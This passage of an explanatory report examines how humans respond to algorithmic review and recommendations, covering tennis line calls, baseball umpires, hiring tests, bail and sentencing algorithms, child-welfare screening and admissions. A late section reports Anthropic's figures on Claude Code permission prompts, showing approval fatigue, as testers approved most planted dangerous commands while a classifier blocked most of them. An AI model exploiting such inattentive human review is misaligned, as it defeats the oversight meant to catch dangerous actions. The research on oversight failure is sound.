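Neither change is convincing by itself. Their p-values, the chance of a difference at least that large if review had no effect, are 0.052 and 0.256. The evidence is stronger when the two changes are compared, as the change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with a p-value of 0.034.

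Tournaments also didn't adopt review at random. Nearly all the matches without it came from earlier dates, and a larger share of them came from top-tier events. When the researchers used only tournaments that appear in both periods, the 14.5-point gap shrank to 10.2 and the p-value rose to 0.152. However, a leading tennis official of the time told them that the pool of umpires and their training had stayed much the same, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Review probably caused the gap, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

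### Why would officials prefer "in"?

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials who are unsure call the ball in to avoid the problems that follow when a challenge overturns an "out" call. If they call an out ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows the mistake, the challenger gets the point. But if they call a good ball out, the call stops the rally, and nobody can restart it from the same position. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. One of the players may well dispute that ruling.

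A simple model makes the reasoning clearer. Let *r* be the official's estimate of the probability that the ball was in, and let *c*<sub>in</sub> and *c*<sub>out</sub> be what it costs him to call "in" or "out" wrongly. He does better to call "in" when (1 − *r*)*c*<sub>in</sub> is less than *rc*<sub>out</sub>, or:

*r* > *c*<sub>in</sub>/(*c*<sub>in</sub> + *c*<sub>out</sub>)

If wrongly calling a ball "in" and wrongly calling it "out" are equally bad for an official, he should make whichever call is more likely to be right. If a wrong "out" is twice as bad for him, he should call "in" whenever he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the ball was in. An official can therefore change his calls without seeing the ball any better or worse.

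How much an official wants to avoid a mistake depends on how likely it is to be reversed and how unpleasant the reversal would be. When the ball landed within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An official who disliked all reversals equally would therefore lean towards "out", and would call "in" only if at least 61% sure the ball was in. Officials instead moved towards "in", which makes sense in this model only if they found having an "out" call overturned at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call overturned.

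During a match, officials also became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely to after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction to an overturned "out" was 8.9 points larger per reversal than the reaction to an overturned "in" (p = 0.032). This fits the proposed explanation, but the difference is less certain when the researchers estimate separate effects for the first, second and later reversals. Another limitation is that players chose which calls to challenge.

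Another plausible explanation is that officials were correcting a bias. Before review, they called "in" only 43% of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, though presumably about half of them were in. With review, the figure rose to 49%. Officials may have learned from the stadium screen that balls that looked out were often in. In that case, *r* would have changed in the model while the costs stayed the same.

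Correcting a bias would explain the main result about as well, but it doesn't fit the results for serves. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the share of wrong calls rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. If officials were only correcting a bias, that share should have fallen. Both explanations may be partly right, and the study can't separate them.

### Did officials become more accurate?

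Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, with a standard error of 0.8. The true change could plausibly range from a fall of nearly three points to a rise of about half a point. There is no sign that officials relaxed because the machine would catch their mistakes, but we can't be confident that they improved either.

Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that umpires "became more accurate" and that their mistake rate fell by 8%. The current estimate, a fall of 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, is also about 8%, but the researchers now say that it isn't statistically significant. Lee and colleagues repeat the older conclusion in their baseball study.

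The average also combines different effects. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, errors fell by about two points on both serves and other shots, a statistically significant drop for each. Officials may have paid more attention, which would help with calls that were difficult but possible to get right. Extra attention probably can't help much with a serve at 150 km/h that lands a centimetre from the line.

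All these figures are for the first call, before any challenge. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions were "way better" with Hawk-Eye.

### How much is review worth?

A tournament deciding whether to buy a review system might count its officials' current errors and estimate how many the system would correct. Almog and colleagues call this the engineering benchmark. They compare it with a calculation that uses the calls officials made under review. The table gives both per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line; small discrepancies are due to rounding.

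| | No review | Review, if officials called as before | Review, as officials actually called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in at first | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrongly called out at first | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Still wrong at the end | 13.88 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

Review removes 4.86 errors per 100 calls, compared with the 3.68 that the benchmark predicts. If every error does the same harm and corrections cost nothing, the tournament could justify spending about 32% more on review. This figure is a rough illustration because the extra reduction comes from the fall in first-call errors, and the table uses raw figures. The fall is smaller and not statistically significant once the researchers control for differences between matches.

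The result can reverse when one kind of error is worse than the other. Let *w* be the loss from an error that stands, *k* the cost of putting a corrected error right, and *η* the share of first mistakes that review corrects. A first mistake then costs, on average:

(1 − *η*)*w* + *ηk*

Multiplying this by the change in the number of first mistakes of each kind gives the value that the officials' response adds to review. If corrections do no harm themselves, the response adds 1.57*w*<sub>out</sub> − 0.39*w*<sub>in</sub> per 100 calls. This is negative when a wrong "in" does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out", so review is then less valuable than the benchmark predicts, even though fewer errors remain.

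The researchers' example uses Hawk-Eye's 2007 price of up to $50,000 per court per week, or about $80 per close call. Suppose a wrong "in" is ten times as harmful as a wrong "out". By the benchmark, the system pays for itself if a wrong "out" costs at least $386. With the officials' actual calls, that threshold rises to $435. An organisation that relied on the benchmark and put the cost of a wrong "out" at $400 would buy the system and lose money on it.

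The officials' response matters even more when correcting an error does harm of its own. If a correction does as much harm as leaving the error, review can help only by improving first calls. On the figures in the table, review would then do more harm than good if a wrong "in" were more than about 3.4 times as bad as a wrong "out", even if the system itself were free.

That is unlikely in tennis, where a player usually loses a point whichever mistake the official makes. It is easier to imagine in a court, since most people think it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. In a hypothetical example David Almog gave Kellogg Insight, a bail judge releases a defendant, and an algorithm overrules him because it rates the defendant as too dangerous. The judge might respond by releasing fewer people. If the algorithm could block releases but not detentions, he could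 avoid being overruled by detaining everyone, and the people he wrongly detained would have no remedy.

### Baseball umpires in 2026

Reversing a ball or strike is usually simpler than reversing an "out" call in tennis, because the count changes and the game continues without a further ruling. If officials changed their calls only because some reversals are awkward to resolve, baseball's challenge system should have had little effect on umpires.

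Umpires changed their calls a lot in 2026. Lee and colleagues compared that season with the trend over the previous eleven, using 4.1 million pitches. The zone in which umpires called strikes shrank more than expected from the trend at the bottom and on both sides, but not at the top. Umpires mainly moved the boundary of the zone, since their consistency around the edge stayed close to its earlier trend.

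As in tennis, one kind of error fell much more than the other. When the most common type of fastball passed just outside the zone, umpires called it a strike 42% of the time in 2015–25 but only 25% of the time in 2026. This error fell by 33% to 51% for each of the six pitch types in the study. The opposite error, calling a pitch inside the zone a ball, barely changed for most types but rose from 13% to 18% for changeups, which are deliberately slow.

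It is hard to say how much of this came from the prospect of being overruled, because the league introduced its new strike zone at the same time. The researchers measured every season against the new zone, so many of the earlier "errors" were strikes in the zone umpires had usually called. Every umpire also switched at once, so there was no comparison group. Much of the change may just be umpires learning the new zone, as the league wanted.

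Umpires' calls after a particular reversal are better evidence. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with umpires whose calls it had upheld (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the umpire seemed to call a smaller zone there, but this result is less certain (p = 0.145). Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. Almog and colleagues also cite a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and others, *Avoiding Being Caught*, which found that umpires can shift their threshold during a game when the pressure from challenges is lopsided.

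Review may also have made umpires less deferential to famous players. Before 2026, umpires tended to give a smaller strike zone to batters with several All-Star selections than to other batters, and a larger one to star pitchers than to other pitchers. Lee and colleagues found that these differences narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. Opponents can now expose such favouritism on the stadium screen. But umpires still varied the zone with the count, calling the largest when the batter had three balls and no strikes and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

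### Umpires who stop making the calls

Full automation leaves umpires with no practice at judging pitches. Some minor leagues gave umpires automated calls from 2021 or 2022, and some of those umpires later moved to leagues without them. In *Essays on Human Capital*, Cho (2024) compared their accuracy after the move with that of umpires who had never had automated calls.

The automated calls raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. After umpires lost them, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they had any help, and 3.7 points less accurate on the harder pitches. The shortfall was 3.6 points in the first game without the automated calls and still 1.0 point late in the season. It was 4.7 points for the best quarter of umpires and a statistically insignificant 0.9 points for the least skilled.

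Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain all of it. Minor-league umpires lost the whole 2020 season to the pandemic, but in their first month back their accuracy fell by only 0.8 points relative to major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. Umpires returning from automated calls were 2.9 points worse over their first five games behind the plate, about a month's work. Cho suggests the machine may have reduced their incentive to keep practising.

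There are two other possible reasons for the fall. Many minor-league stadiums lacked tracking cameras, so people plotted the pitches by hand and may have let the umpire's call influence where they put them. An umpire could then seem to get worse by moving to a stadium with a different method. When Cho used only hand-plotted positions, the fall was still 1.5 points, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The automated zone was also wider and shorter than the ordinary one for most of this period, and some umpires may have kept calling the automated zone out of habit. But the same umpires also did worse at first base, where the strike zone is irrelevant. Teams asked for about 0.1 more replay reviews per game there, and the whole increase came from calls that the replay officials overturned.

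These findings support the suspicion that Wimbledon's chair umpires will be out of practice when the line calling fails. As a precaution, officials could work some matches without the machine. The top minor leagues tried a similar split in 2023, using automated calls from Tuesday to Thursday and leaving the rest of the week to the umpires, partly to prepare them for the major leagues. Even then, umpires were about 0.3 points less accurate after one game with the machine and 1.2 points after two in a row.

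## Outside sport, do human overrides correct the algorithm or bring back the old errors?

Courts and employers have nothing like the cameras that show whether an unchallenged line call was right. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him. Employers can see how long the people they hire stay, but not how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

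Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge jails the ten who would have fled. None of the other 90 flees. Anyone who checks the recommendations against only those 90 outcomes will conclude that the algorithm was always right, although the judge corrected it ten times.

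People may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, calls this the omitted payoff problem (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). A judge may give a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score because she thinks he is less to blame than an older man, even though she agrees that he is likely to reoffend. A study that counts only new crimes will record her decision as a bad prediction. A tennis umpire has no comparable reason to call a ball in when he knows it was out.

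### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; journal version 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company supplied an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

The firms mainly wanted workers to stay. Among those who had left, the median tenure was 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Locations introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so it evidently contained useful information.

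The researchers then looked at managers who hired against the ratings. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. For every yellow applicant a manager hired, the researchers counted the greens who were not hired, and for every red, they counted the greens and yellows who were not hired. They divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The manager passed over six greens to hire that yellow, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced 50, so the manager's exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

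Managers who often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with other managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew something it had missed, because those who overruled it most should then have hired the best people. The test also increased the time people stayed by less at locations where managers often overruled it: by 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 0.09 at one a standard deviation above average.

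This comparison still leaves out the rejected applicants. To address this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Those eventually hired probably weren't typical of everyone the managers passed over, so these results only partly make up for the missing data.

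The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned him down would look as if he had overruled the test. But the result was similar for groups that had at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers who often overruled the test also didn't seem to be accepting workers who would leave sooner in return for higher output. Among the 62,427 workers whose output the researchers could measure, those hired by managers with high exception rates were no more productive.

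The firms didn't assign discretion at random, and the findings cover simple jobs that people do alone. Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work. They also say that these managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager who hired an applicant rated red might therefore never have heard that he left after a month.

### Judges who overrule a bail recommendation

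*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, with misconduct defined as a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges could not lawfully pursue other aims, so the omitted payoff problem is much smaller than in sentencing.

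An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been a fair estimate for all defendants. No judge did, but some released over 95% and others little more than 70%. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This put the rate for all defendants at 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. They did the same for defendants below each cut-off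 in the risk score.

The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. Without this step, a lenient judge might look unskilled simply because she had released more of the risky defendants.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have done by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90%. But it could be true, because the people whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

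When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers added the weights in case the judges were concentrating on serious crime and worrying less about missed court dates. The figure was 95% when the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model.

### The accuracy test applied to bail

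These results allow a rough version of the accuracy test, which compares the errors a reviewer corrects with the correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. The table scales the study's figures to 10,000 defendants. The misconduct figures for released people follow from the study's averages. Those for detained people come from subtracting the figures for released people from the extrapolated totals, so they are much less reliable.

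| Recommendation | What the judge did | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 7,390 | 1,060 |
| Release | Detained (override) | 1,010 | 100 |
| Detain | Detained | 740 | 60 |
| Detain | Released (override) | 860 | 250 |

A recommendation counts as wrong if it would have released someone who went on to misbehave or detained someone who wouldn't have. By this measure, the algorithm made 2,450 errors. Judges corrected 710 of them, by releasing 610 people who behaved and detaining 100 who would have misbehaved. But they also overrode 1,160 correct recommendations, by detaining 910 people who would have behaved and releasing 250 who misbehaved. Errors therefore rose to 2,900. Judges corrected 29% of the wrong recommendations (*s*) and overrode 15% of the correct ones (*f*), so *f*/*s* is 0.53. Overrides reduce errors only if this ratio is below the odds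 that a recommendation was wrong, which were 2,450/7,550, or 0.32.

This result doesn't depend on the uncertain figures. Even if the people whom judges detained against the recommendation were twice as likely to misbehave as those they released in line with it, wrongful overrides would still outnumber repairs, by about 970 to 900.

The count gives a needless detention the same weight as a case of misconduct. By that standard the city should release everybody, which would cause only 1,470 errors, so a city that detains anyone must consider misconduct worse. But if the extrapolation is right, the overrides as a whole did worse than the recommendations under any weighting, because the judges ended up with more of both errors. They had 1,310 cases of misconduct, compared with 1,160 under the recommendations, and 1,590 needless detentions, compared with 1,290.

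Decisions to release someone against the recommendation were right about seven times in ten, compared with about one in ten for decisions to detain someone against it. Much of that difference arises because most defendants behave if released, whatever their score. The difference still suggests that a court worried about overrides should look most closely at the ones that put people in jail.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

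About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a noise-adjusted correlation of 0.64, so luck can't explain all of the differences between judges. The estimates are too imprecise to pick out individual judges with confidence, but the researchers could sort them into two groups. On average, misconduct rates were 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's in the better group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group.

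Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Judges usually got these facts from a written report rather than from meeting the defendant, and decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report included details such as the defendant's address, the full charges and any warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct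 particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with an aggravating factor that did predict misconduct, such as being a threat to a victim.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

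Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct even if she releases exactly the people the algorithm would have released. The study can't cleanly separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of choosing whom to release.

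### Overrides that serve a different goal

Sentencing judges may lawfully consider much more than the risk of another crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores in Virginia's felony sentencing, a scheme meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They reported in a 2019 version that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

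When the judges departed from the recommendations, they were consistently lenient towards young defendants. Young defendants reoffend more often, so a risk score counts their youth against them, but courts have long considered them less blameworthy. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence may therefore accept the score's prediction but reject its use in sentencing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marriage and employment were also associated with leniency, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the algorithm's advice would imply. The same discretion that allowed mercy towards the young, which a court can defend in public, also allowed harsher treatment of Black defendants, which it can't. In the study's simulation, strictly following the recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. The accuracy test can't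 settle whether the judges' overrides made things worse, because that depends on how much one values each of those results.

Homeless services face a similar conflict. Caseworkers in St. Louis place households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and does more to stabilise people's lives. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) notes that policy often gives priority to the most vulnerable, while managers may judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed. The most vulnerable household may not be the one that would benefit most from transitional housing.

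In the records, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever service had recently gained free places. They also overrode the default most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. A household's needs presumably don't depend on the day of the week, though staffing and intake schedules might explain the pattern. Pokharel and colleagues had to infer the default rule from past placements, and they assumed in their model that a caseworker can see who would benefit. The study therefore explains why a sensible caseworker might override a needs-based rule, but doesn't show that the households did better as a result.

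### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without providing any new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores. From June 2011, they also received an explicit recommendation, but only for defendants below a certain score, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). This let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For defendants near the cut-off, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

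Albright suggests that judges risked less blame for a mistake when they followed a recommendation, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. Tennis officials seem to have responded to a similar incentive when they leaned towards the call that would be less awkward if reversed. But judges may also have found an explicit recommendation more persuasive than a number, and the increase in leniency alone can't rule that out.

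In an earlier paper on the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants. A recommendation that doesn't take race into account can therefore still widen a racial gap if judges follow it more often for white defendants.

Elections also seem to make judges want protection from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. So judges may override less because they fear bad publicity, rather than because they have learned when to trust the algorithm.

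### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, using a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether screeners could tell when a score was wrong.

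Screeners could detect wrong scores to some extent. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The design avoids much of the missing-outcomes problem because the researchers could compare the displayed score with the one the system should have shown, without knowing what later happened to every child.

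The hiring managers and most of the bail judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended, whereas the screeners were resisting one that had malfunctioned, and they could consult the caller's account and the family's records themselves. The screeners' case is a good reason to keep someone who can notice a fault, but it doesn't show that they would improve on correctly calculated scores.

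*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied screeners in the same county. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

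A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. Other people with discretion don't reliably reduce disparities. In the bail study, only about a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm would have.

People may also do better than an algorithm that is too cautious. The first randomised trial of risk scores in a court varied whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice in 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the advice followed it 70% of the time, but that this made no significant difference to their error rates. The algorithm's recommendations had a higher rate of false alarms than unaided decisions, and following them would have meant imposing cash bail unnecessarily often. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated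 Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the trial as covering a single judge, so the result may simply reflect that she was a good one.

### People and machines together

The broadest evidence comes from laboratory-style experiments in many fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than a person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

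People and machines working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, but adding a person to a better machine tended to make the results worse. This is roughly what the accuracy test predicts. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, went significantly better.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems in them are old, and an average over medical images, fake reviews and other tasks is weak evidence about any particular office. Many experiments like these are also short. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people change as they keep using a system. They propose measuring the effect of someone's first encounter with a system separately from the effect of getting used to it. A helpful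 tool might look useless at first because nobody trusts it yet, or excellent until people stop checking it.

In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time, so an experiment that stopped after the first few months would have overestimated their influence.

### What separates useful discretion from harmful discretion

Having information that the algorithm lacks doesn't guarantee a better decision. Every bail judge received the same kind of report, and most of them used the extra facts badly. The hiring managers had résumés and interviews as well as test scores, yet those who most often relied on their own judgement hired people who left sooner. An organisation needs some evidence that the extra facts predict the outcome before it lets people use them to override a recommendation. The child-welfare screeners are a more promising case because they could check a score against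 directly relevant records.

Consistency matters partly because a person's usual judgement may be better than her individual decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the decisions of bail judges in another dataset, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model did better at reducing crime than the judges it copied. The model kept the judges' habits but presumably removed much of their day-to-day variation. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges would also have done better by following their own usual pattern, but the better judges would have done worse because their departures from it contained useful information.

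Good feedback is rare. A bail judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but can never learn that a detained defendant would have behaved. She therefore sees her mistakes only when she is too lenient, which may teach her to detain too many people. In laboratory studies, ordinary people predicted reoffending quite well when they were told after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in other studies that gave no such feedback. The tasks were artificial and used short, tidy descriptions, so these studies are only weak evidence that feedback would help a judge. Still, a firm could cheaply tell its hiring managers how long the people they hired against the test's advice stayed, compared with those hired on its advice.

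An override that reflects a different goal has to be assessed differently. If a judge shortens a young man's sentence because of his age and he reoffends, that doesn't prove her wrong, since she may have expected it. But if she really has a different goal, she should treat other young offenders the same way and be able to defend it openly. If Virginia's courts want youth to count in a defendant's favour, they could build that into the recommendation. Judges would then have less reason to override it on principle, and it would be easier to check whether the remaining overrides were good predictions.

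## What happens when the human reviewer only approves?

The judges and hiring managers who overrode algorithms so often at least formed their own opinions, but other reviewers hardly ever change anything. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value).

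A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody is checking, because even a perfect reviewer would agree 97% of the time with a machine that was right 97% of the time. Most RisCanvi ratings may be low-risk ones that nobody has reason to dispute.

### How review turns into approval

Even diligent reviewers can end up approving everything. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and a proper check takes five minutes. Finding one error then takes 500 minutes on average, more than an eight-hour day. A reviewer who has to clear 200 cases in that day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and she soon learns that approving without a check is right 99 times in 100.

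More time may not help a reviewer who has only the information the system used. She can tell whether the system got a claimant's income wrong if she has his payslips, but with only the system's own income figure, she can do little except check that it looks normal. RisCanvi also shows users its assessment first and then offers buttons to confirm or modify it, so they never have to record their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this anchors their judgement to the system's assessment.

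Fear of blame also discourages overrides, and it may have led Kentucky's bail judges to follow lenient recommendations. An office adds to the pressure when it requires a supervisor's approval to disagree with the machine but not to agree with it. Allegheny County did this for some of its child-welfare screeners' decisions.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software by running commands on the programmer's computer. For a long time, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

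Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Most commands are safe, so the 97% is weak evidence of inattention. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though long sessions may have differed in other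 ways.

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who answers 10,000 requests will see ten dangerous ones and, at the testers' rate, stop one or two.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. If both had checked every command, the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

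Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Because the experiment covered only dangerous commands, it measures the hit rate, *s*, but not the false-alarm rate, *f*, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, since the user may prefer another. Still, people who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do read plans, presumably because plans come less often and users have opinions about what's in them.

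### Automation bias in an experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as the officials at Aston Villa did when the referee's watch didn't signal a goal. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

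*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows more clearly how people correct a machine. In the study, 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of American high-school students in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles with nine facts each, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject.

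Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether they wanted recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected recommendations from the two sources that differed by no more than two percentiles. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could change it first, though they got the source they had chosen only 60% of the time. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, but they got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

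Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time rather than just approving them. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who couldn't make changes (p = 0.04). They also felt more confident in their predictions (48 points out of 100, compared with 41).

Participants' corrections were least useful when the recommendations were furthest off. About a quarter of the recommendations were at least 26 percentiles from the student's true rank, which Sele and Chugunova counted as a large error. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the more accurate ones (p = 0.02). When they made a change, they moved the recommendations with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

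Automation bias explains only part of this. Participants were as likely to change a recommendation from the model as one from a person, but they changed the model's by about 0.9 percentiles less. They failed to single out large errors from either source.

The most likely reason is that participants had no way to recognise those errors. A model that predicts from nine facts does worst on students whose results don't fit their profile. Participants saw the same nine facts, so the worst recommendations would often have looked sensible. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who have no independent information, but much weaker evidence about those who do. Sele and Chugunova accept that experts might intervene better, but point out that experts may also rely less on good advice, which would make their decisions worse.

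### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

College admissions officers have plenty of independent information. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. The experiment tested whether expert readers correct for arbitrary differences between algorithms or pass them on to applicants.

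The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same method and the same kinds of facts for both, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. The average gap across all applicants was 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

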